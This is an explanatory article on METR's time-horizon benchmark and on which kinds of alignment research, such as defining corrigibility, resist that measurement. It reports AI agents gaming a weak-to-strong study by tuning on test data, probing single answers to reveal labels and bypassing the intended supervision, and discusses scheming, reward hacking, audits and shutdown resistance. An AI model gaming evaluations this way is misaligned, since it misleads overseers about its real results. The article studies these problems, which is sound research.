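# Which kinds of alignment research resist measurement by task-length benchmarks

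## What does a task-length benchmark measure?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. It ranges from engineering and experiment, such as training a monitor to catch a misbehaving system, to work closer to philosophy, such as working out what it would mean for a machine to have a goal. People want to know when AI will be able to do this research because AI already speeds up the rest of AI development. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from an outside assessment of the AI company Anthropic that the company appears to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is capabilities progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. If AI automates the rest of AI development long before it can do alignment research, the methods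 for keeping systems safe will lag behind the systems.

The best-known basis for forecasts of this kind is a chart by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. METR rates each system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), by two statisticians at Berkeley, credits the chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown of AI development. The chart's relevance to alignment research depends on what goes into it.

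METR chose human time as its scale because ordinary benchmarks saturate. Their problems are usually of similar difficulty, so systems score badly at first and within a few years score about as high as errors in the benchmark allow. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the method, said in the podcast interview AXRP's *47* (2026) that researchers had been comparing successive saturated benchmarks by intuition, and that METR wanted a single axis for many years of progress. Rein also wanted to understand why systems that could solve olympiad mathematics still failed at errands with several steps. A problem can be hard because few people know enough to solve it or because it takes many steps in a row, and the time a human needs tracks the number of steps more closely than the knowledge required. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method,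 gives the related reason that AI agents struggled more with long sequences of actions than with any single step.

### From a task to a time horizon

METR begins by choosing tasks, and the 170 in its first suite came from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning engineering problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which take between one and 30 seconds, short enough to measure systems from before 2023. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Inferring from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing the program that does it, takes 56 minutes. Writing custom graphics-processor code to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies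 thirtyfold takes eight hours.

Next, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. For the first suite, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's human baseline is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of a single slow one. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the baseline is two hours. METR leaves out failed attempts, which is a problem for questions nobody has yet solved. When a task has no usable human time, a researcher estimates one, as happened for 21 tasks in the first suite.

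The AI system then attempts every task about eight times, inside a program that gives it tools and returns their results. Software scores each attempt. Many tasks can only be passed or failed, and METR converts graded scores into success or failure using a threshold that represents human performance. For HCAST, the threshold is the target score the human contractors were trying to reach, and for RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. METR's staff also review suspicious runs, because a system sometimes finds a way to earn the score without doing the task.

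The last step is a logistic curve, fitted separately to each system, which relates its chance of success to the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's human baseline, and METR fits h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. So h is the system's time horizon, or more exactly its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, with each doubling of task length multiplying the odds of success by exp(−β).

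Suppose a system has h = 16 hours and β = 0.6, which are invented values. A 2-hour task is three doublings below the 16-hour horizon. Three times 0.6 is 1.8, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.8)) is about 0.86, so the system succeeds about 86% of the time. On a 32-hour task, one doubling above the horizon, it succeeds about 35% of the time. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings below the horizon, so the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.2 hours. That is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

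METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its measurements, addresses the most common misreadings of the horizon. A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, and AI agents usually work several times faster on the tasks they finish. A system's chance of success also varies widely among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours, the system succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks of around that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in data on 26 systems. If attempts at a task were independent draws from the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Task length therefore misses much of what makes a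 particular task hard for an AI system.

The human times also come from people who start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. When METR timed people on a few repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code, and the AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours of work for someone new to the project, which may take someone who knows it only a few minutes. Repetition doesn't make a task longer either, since METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

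### What the calculation needs

The method needs a fixed task statement, a scoring rule, a human baseline, and a sample of tasks that represents the work of interest. The fixed statement lets a contractor and an AI system attempt the same task. METR writes its tasks so that nobody needs earlier conversations or tacit knowledge to start. The scoring rule marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and it must take little effort to apply because one evaluation involves about a thousand runs. Rein said METR works mostly with software partly because it is hard to write a program to score the quality of a summary or a piece of fiction.

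Even software tasks can have flawed statements and scoring rules. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that in January 2026 METR removed 15 tasks from its suite and changed 53 others, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a system could easily cheat.

The human baseline, which is the time people take to complete a task, determines where the task falls on the time axis. Without a baseline, an AI system's success on the task can count towards a score but not towards a time horizon. The horizon also depends on which tasks are sampled, so it always describes the system's performance on a particular collection of tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, at different absolute levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

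### The trend since March 2025

When METR announced the method in March 2025, the leading system was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of just under an hour. Kwa and colleagues traced a trend line from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. The best horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Even then, o3 lay above the line by more than chance would readily explain, which hints that the pace had picked up in 2024.

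Version 1.1 of the suite followed in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, and 31 of them would take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR re-ran 14 systems on it, and several horizons moved a good deal even though the systems themselves had not changed:

| AI system | 50% horizon on the first suite (minutes) | 50% horizon on version 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
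| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

Estimates for older systems fell and those for newer ones rose, so the trend line became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the first suite to 131 on version 1.1, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest systems. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different difficulty range, and regards the shift as a tradeoff for a better suite.

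METR published the current figures on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and METR also tried some open-ended tasks that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, a figure it takes from The Information, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

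The best horizon grew from an hour to a 40-hour week in about twenty months, faster than either a well-informed forecaster or the original extrapolation predicted. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In the original extrapolation, Kwa and colleagues expected the horizon to pass a month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That is about two doublings from 40 hours, so at 3.6 months per doubling the horizon would reach it around mid-2027.

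It is harder to tell how much the pace of progress has increased. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is roughly half the figure from 2025 but longer than the 89 days that METR found on version 1.1 for systems since 2024. A doubling time is hard to interpret without its starting year and task suite, and a comparison that changes both cannot separate faster progress from a different choice of tasks.

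### Saturation and wide error bars

Any actual task suite has an upper limit, even though human time was supposed to be a scale without one. To locate the point where a system succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including a good number that the system usually fails. A suite is saturated once a system can do nearly everything in it. Few failures then remain for estimating the upper part of the curve, so a wide range of horizons fits the data almost equally well.

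Claude Opus 4.6 reached that state in February 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the interval is more than twice as long as the longest task in the suite. The interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the current pace. Cotra notes in the same post that the dataset had 19 software engineering tasks that would take people longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the existing suite.

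Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and METR has now added them, but it is hard to measure how long they take people. Four attempts at a week-long task, about the usual number for METR's shorter ones, would take 160 hours of skilled labour, and some of the attempts would fail. In version 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. Faisal reports that the human times in the November suite are mostly estimates. METR has therefore extended the scale by relying on weaker evidence, and a horizon of "about a week" depends largely on experts' estimates of what people can do in a week.

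### What survives re-analysis

Several people have refitted METR's data with other assumptions. The exact horizons move a lot. The doubling time mostly holds.

In a note on its modelling assumptions, written when Opus 4.6 was the top system, METR reports that a curve-fitting mistake had inflated the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to a fifth. It also lists choices that were not mistakes but could reasonably have been made differently. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by as much as 35% and can double the 80% horizons. Dropping the publicly available tasks, which a careful analyst might do, cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7, and almost all of that drop comes from a handful of RE-Bench problems.

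In one check, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the system had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though those successes would make Opus 4.6 a strictly better system. A few failures on easy tasks force the logistic curve to be shallow, and a shallow curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can fall steeply where the system begins to struggle. Part of the 12 hours therefore came from failures on easy tasks.

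The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. In noisy data the longest values tend to be overestimates, which raises the measured horizons of the strongest systems. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. It still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

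Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the 228 tasks of version 1.1, and their curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the standard method on all twelve of their measures. Difficulty rises steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An advance from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. The flat stretch mainly affects long-outdated systems, but the line also may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where the November suite has only begun to measure. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Release dates are not used in fitting the horizons,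 so the fitting method does not build in that trend.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), released in late November by a pseudonymous analyst, is the most direct test of the doubling time. It carries the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

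If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, which on a logarithmic scale shifts the line up without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about the choice of tasks. An unusually easy sample makes all systems look better, so they trusted the slope more than any single horizon. For a forecaster, an error by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, shifts the predicted date at which a system reaches a given horizon by only a little over four months at the current pace.

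An error that grows with task length would change the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks, but lacks the data to test this. If so, the recorded times for the longer tasks would be too short, and the chart would understate the growth. Changing the tasks can also alter the measured rate, as it did in January 2026, when the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth but stayed within the earlier confidence interval.

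All these analyses take the tasks as given. Nguyen and Fithian list the conditions under which a time horizon would be a sound measure of capability, including that the tasks represent real ones and that human time means the same thing from task to task. They assume these two hold and test only how well human time predicts difficulty and whether equal steps along the scale are equal gains. Each of the 228 tasks had a fixed statement and a program to score it, so refitting the data from them cannot show whether work with neither would follow the same trend.

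## Which parts of alignment research have a checkable result?

Some alignment research closely resembles METR's tasks. A team that wants a chatbot to flatter its users less can run a public benchmark before and after training it, and have software compute the difference. Other work, such as deciding what evidence would justify calling a system safe, has neither a fixed problem statement nor a scoring rule. Most projects include both kinds of work. Researchers have proposed several ways to tell the two apart, which do not all draw the line in the same place.

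### Crisp, fuzzy and conceptual

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that research tasks lie on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, adopts the spectrum and defines its ends. A task is crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on whether an attempt meets them, as with proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the outcome. Examples include working out what a research paper implies and identifying the objects in a photograph.

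*Benchmarking Real Work*, a series of posts on evaluating AI systems, gives two reasons a task can be fuzzy. The goal may be unclear, as when a manager asks for code that is "easier to maintain", or it may be clear enough but hard to check whether an attempt reached it. "Make sure this system never deceives its users" is an example of the second, since no finite number of honest answers would prove that it never does.

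A fuzzy task can still be easy to grade. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people recognise buses reliably enough for their answers to train and test a machine. Bowkis and colleagues therefore single out hard-to-supervise tasks, the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Having several people judge the same work tends to cancel random errors but not systematic ones, so experts can approve work that is wrong. For example, physicists of the 19th century widely accepted that light waves travel through a medium called the luminiferous aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

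Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than research on AI capabilities, because capabilities are usually easy to measure. A developer trains a model, runs a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. Alignment researchers need to know whether a deployed system takes harmful actions, but nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system to find out. They therefore measure proxies, such as scores on honesty tests, signals from inside the neural network, or the behaviour of weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much a proxy reveals about the system they care about.

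Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, classify questions rather than tasks. They call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. The nature of free will is a standard example. The question of whether a fast algorithm for factoring large numbers exists is open but not conceptual, because a proof would settle it. The group restated the idea in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), defining conceptual reasoning as reasoning that relies heavily on argument, with little empirical evidence and no practically verifiable answer.

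These distinctions overlap, but crispness depends on the criteria for judging an attempt, difficulty of supervision depends on the people judging it, and whether a question is conceptual depends on what could settle it. The existence of the aether was never a conceptual question, since experiments could bear on it, but physicists judged it poorly for decades. A conceptual question can also contain parts that people judge fairly well. Few would claim to know whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but if its defender has restricted the theory to finite cases, most readers can see that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset from judgments of this sort.

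Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts areas of research by how people evaluate the work. In "number go up" areas, researchers try to improve a precise quantity, such as a model's error in predicting text. In normal science, they also ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, and they can test their answers with more experiments or with mathematics. In conceptual research, they can evaluate work only by thinking and arguing about it. Within alignment, Carlsmith contrasts empirical research, which relies on experiments, with conceptual research, which includes clarifying the nature of agency, describing threats and criticising safety methods that nobody can test yet.

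Carlsmith divides research by how it can be evaluated, not by how much original thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check it against observations and mathematics. The category also depends on timing. A forecast about AI in 2035 will eventually turn out right or wrong, but too late for someone who has to rely on it in 2026. Research can also change category. Whether a model might behave well in training to deceive its developers was once a purely theoretical question, but capable models have since made parts of it testable.

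Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating the empirical part of alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one in philosophy, politics and futurism. Philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about its conclusions, so some evaluation is possible, but Carlsmith still sees the level of disagreement as a reason for pessimism.

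### Five kinds of work

Sorting alignment research by what the researcher hands over at the end shows where the four requirements of METR's method fail.

| What the researcher produces | Example | Fixed statement | Scoring rule | Human baseline | Representative sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A higher score on a fixed metric | Training a strong model with a weak model's labels | Yes | Yes | Obtainable, if people can reach the target score | Only of problems that have a metric |
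| A proof in a fixed formal setting | A theorem about what a judge can learn from a debate | Yes | Yes | Obtainable for theorems people have proved | Only of problems with a formal statement |
| An experiment and its interpretation | Testing whether training on insecure code makes a model misaligned | For the procedure | For the procedure | For the procedure | No |
| A definition, formal model or research direction | Deciding how to measure supervision by a weaker model | No | No | No | No |
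| An overall safety assessment | Estimating whether the next model is safe to deploy | In outline | No | Only for the time to write one | No |

Raising a score on a fixed metric comes closest to the tasks in METR's suite. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten alignment failures that already had benchmarks, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Setting a human baseline for this work takes more care, because no particular score marks it as finished. Alignment metrics would need a threshold based on human performance, like the one METR set for RE-Bench.

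**Proofs.** The theorem in the table has a proof that a mathematician can check line by line. The theorem comes from a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei to have two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. They proved that, in an idealised model, a judge who can do only quick checks can watch two perfect debaters and decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Without the debate, the same judge can decide only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once someone supplies them.

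Checking the proof does not establish how well the theorem applies to debates with real judges. Bowkis, Irving and colleagues point out that existing debate proposals assume a human will judge each small step correctly. In alignment research, some steps would require difficult judgments, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Debate also breaks a claim into a deductive argument, while evidence about safety comes as probabilities that depend on one another. So even if the proof is correct, its relevance to alignment remains a matter of judgment. Cooper and colleagues describe the same problem in the study of voting, where mathematicians can prove that a set of axioms is contradictory but cannot prove that a formal definition captures what people mean by fairness.

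In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that language models became notably misaligned after fine-tuning, or further training, on insecure computer code. A contractor could repeat that experiment from written instructions, and METR could time the work and score whether the result was the same. Neither the time nor the score would measure how well researchers can explain the result. To explain it, they still have to find out whether the effect comes from something general about training or from features of the chosen models and code, and whether other training data would produce it. Carlsmith counts this study as empirical alignment research and is fairly optimistic about evaluating such work, since rival explanations usually lead to testable predictions. Experiments on AI models are also much faster than experiments in biology, and researchers can inspect the models' internals.

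**Definitions and directions.** A METR task starts from a given problem statement, but in this kind of work the researcher has to produce the statement. In 2023, Burns and colleagues turned the worry that people will have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves into an experiment with two models and a number to improve. Anyone given that experiment and number has a crisp task, but Burns and colleagues had no such statement to start from. Carlsmith classes the early papers on debate and similar methods as conceptual alignment research for the related reason that nobody could test the proposals when they appeared.

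**Safety assessments.** For Bowkis and colleagues, the final product of an automated alignment programme is an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. The estimate has to be calibrated, or no more and no less confident than the evidence warrants. The question is broadly fixed, but whoever writes the assessment must choose which evidence to gather and how much weight to give it. The evidence may be quite informal. They note that an assessment could even rest implicitly on surveys of research staff, and cite the staff survey in the system card, or safety document, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6.

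An assessment can also be badly wrong even when all the research behind it is right. Suppose an assessor starts at even odds that a system is scheming, then reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten papers depend on one shared assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one paper, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the probability is about 33%. The assessor has to estimate how much the papers overlap, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that some of the overlap will be unknown.

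Even the first two rows of the table don't meet METR's last requirement, a representative sample. *Benchmarking Real Work* criticizes HCAST, the largest collection in METR's first suite, for the same problem. Fuzzy tasks are hard to grade, so benchmark makers tend to leave them out, even though the author expects long software projects to contain more of them than short ones. Similarly, an alignment suite of metrics and theorems would show only how well AI systems do on problems someone has already made measurable.

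### AI agents on a measurable alignment problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a case study from Anthropic, shows how much of an alignment project can be checked. The researchers gave AI agents a problem defined by Burns and colleagues, in which a small, weak model (the teacher) labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger, stronger model (the student) learns from those labels. The teacher stands in for people and the student for an AI system that surpasses them, so a method that gets the student to perform well despite its teacher's mistakes might help people supervise such a system.

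The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the accuracy of the student trained with the teacher's help, and c is the accuracy that the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that the teacher's errors have cost it nothing. If the teacher scored 60% and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a student at 70% would have a PGR of 0.5. (These percentages are invented.)

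Wen and colleagues used two small open models from the Qwen family, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. In the invented example, the two PGRs would correspond to students at 64.6% and 79.4%.

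The agents devised their own methods. One method reached 0.78 by estimating how likely the weak teacher was to be wrong on each example, combining that estimate with the strong model's own guess, and training the student on the resulting labels. Another kept only the half of the examples whose labels best matched the strong model's internal representation of the text. Wen and colleagues describe this idea as alien to them, and they had expected the directions behind some other successful methods to fail.

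The human comparison is loose because the researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had many more working hours. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in about 112 hours. Under METR's RE-Bench convention, that time could serve as a rough human baseline for a PGR of 0.23, but not for 0.97, because nobody knows how long people would need to reach it.

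The 0.97 is probably also too high an estimate of how well the method works. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test data. Some retrained a model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others changed their answer to a single test example and checked whether the score changed, which revealed the correct label. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the researchers disqualified the entries in which they detected cheating.

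Better evidence comes from data that the agents had not used to develop their methods. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods to judging mathematical solutions and computer code, adjusting only the settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code, where it relied on a skill that the strong model lacked.

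Moving to a larger model was less successful. Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the half-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but in the study it is the one with a PGR of 0.78. They suspect that they extracted too little information from the larger model, and since they tried only one method, the test is weak evidence either way.

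### What people had decided beforehand

The agents proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models, read one another's findings and removed components that did not help, which involved plenty of judgment. They did better when they planned their own work than when they had to follow prescribed steps, partly because they could try a small experiment before committing to a large one. However, a bad decision usually wasted only a few hours and showed up as a low score.

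People made the decisions that the score could not correct. Burns and colleagues chose the problem and the metric, including the premise that a small model teaching a large one resembles a person supervising a superhuman AI. Wen and colleagues picked two models far enough apart in ability to leave a gap, and small enough to train in under two hours. They also removed patterns from the data that would have given away the answers, and used the chat data for the main experiment after the agents found ways around the mathematics and coding tasks.

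They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and Anthropic reports that their final PGR was a little under three times the human result, which puts it below 0.7. A few words of human guidance per agent accounted for a considerable part of the gain, at least in this comparison.

Finally, people decided what counted as cheating. On the coding task, the strong model was supposed to learn from its weak teacher whether a program was correct. One agent instead ran the programs against tests and used the results as its answers. This is a sensible way to check code, and it raises the score, but it provides no evidence about supervision by a weaker model. Only someone who knew the purpose of the experiment could rule it out. The researchers had not predicted the agents' tricks, and new ones appeared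 after each attempt to block them.

A task-length benchmark could include the agents' task, but it would not measure the work of choosing the problem, building the test or deciding what the result means for superhuman AI. Wen and colleagues similarly expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations in which agents can improve their scores without exploiting the evaluations' flaws.

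### Making more of the work measurable

Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that better evaluations make the gains more dependable. For each failure, Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 improve scores on several benchmarks at once, and kept another benchmark hidden from them. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

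The study also compared the agents with humans, using 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had each published on one of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea for each of the seven failures covered, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

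They also checked whether the training had damaged the models' general abilities, and rejected a method only if the loss was statistically clear. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but none of the drops was statistically clear, so all ten passed. Someone had to choose that rule, and benchmark scores can't determine whether a more honest or less easily manipulated model is worth such a loss.

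In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The score came from automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour in another and a model grades the result. The best attempt scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This setting is much more realistic than the one with two small Qwen models, though the early version had already received some alignment training.

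Leike, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), argues that many areas of alignment research have already become measurable in this way. PGR is used to evaluate several methods of supervising stronger models, automated audits are used to evaluate the models that companies release, and automated attacks are used to test the controls meant to contain a misbehaving system. In other areas, Leike suggests, researchers could write a scoring guide, let agents optimise against it, and revise it when loopholes turn up. He also reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite much work on them in 2025, and calls the audits a very imperfect metric, though the best available.

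How much this matters depends partly on the size of the remaining part. Leike estimates that decisions based on research taste, an intuition for which ideas are worth pursuing, take only a very small fraction of his team's time, but time is a poor guide to their importance. Choosing a metric may take an afternoon, and if the metric is a bad proxy, researchers may learn little about alignment from the months of experiments that follow. Chen and colleagues also point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Agents that need a score to improve can't work on such a failure until someone notices it and finds a way to measure it.

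Alignment researchers disagree about how much conceptual work remains. Carlsmith observes that some think it is practically the only kind that matters, while others consider it almost irrelevant. He expects the full path to safe superintelligence to require a lot of it, but is cautiously optimistic that people could build an AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers without major advances that can't be tested empirically. Even then, someone would have to weigh varied evidence to judge whether that system was safe to use, which Carlsmith regards as partly conceptual work.

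## Can an open conceptual problem be given a task length?

METR's method needs a fixed statement, a scoring rule, a human baseline and a representative sample of tasks. All four would be hard to provide if METR added "define when an AI system is corrigible", an open problem in alignment research, to its suite. Roughly, an AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it by changing its goals or switching it off. Developers want this property because the goals they give a system may turn out to be wrong, and a system can achieve most goals more easily if nobody can stop it. Researchers have been trying to define corrigibility precisely since at least 2015.

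### The statement keeps changing

The definition has already gone through several versions, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) compares. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues gave four conditions for a corrigible agent. It tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. Elliott Thornley's 2024 version concerns only shutdown. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the button press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently.

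Thorstad changes Thornley's version again so that any request to shut down counts, with or without a button. The agent may also encourage its own shutdown, which Thorstad doesn't assume is undesirable when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Because he wants to examine arguments about existential risk, his main version covers only situations where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

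The table applies these versions to four imagined agents, each of which meets the conditions in every other respect.

| Imagined agent | Soares and colleagues (2015) | Thornley (2024) | Thorstad (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down on request, but lies to its programmers about other matters | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Presses its own shutdown button when it expects to cause a catastrophe | Passes | Fails | Passes |
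| Refuses to shut down when little is at stake | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Always shuts down on request, but does its work badly | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Any two of the definitions disagree about at least two of the agents. The definitions serve different purposes, and Thorstad doesn't offer his as a replacement for the broad one. But METR would have to pick a purpose and a wording before timing anyone, and whoever picked them would already have done part of the research. If METR left the wording open, two contractors could work on different problems, and averaging their times would make no sense.

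### No scoring rule before the answer

Once someone has fixed a definition, some of the remaining work can be checked. Thornley considers an agent that can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or try to prevent the pressing. He makes six assumptions, among them that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. He proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it has the opposite preference.

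As with the debate theorem, checking the proof wouldn't show whether its assumptions fit the agents people will build. Thorstad questions the theorem's application, not the theorem itself. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. This suggests that what an agent prefers in general can differ from what it prefers given a request. He also notes that some natural responses to Thornley reject the assumption about tampering.

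Two papers show how hard it would be to score a proposed solution. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority: deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and, last, its task. It proves that such an agent is exactly corrigible in one round of a formal off-switch game. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) converts nearly any goal into a corrigible one. The agent pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could block changes to its goals without giving anything up, so actually blocking them gains it nothing. Hudson tested this in simple simulated worlds and on prompted language models.

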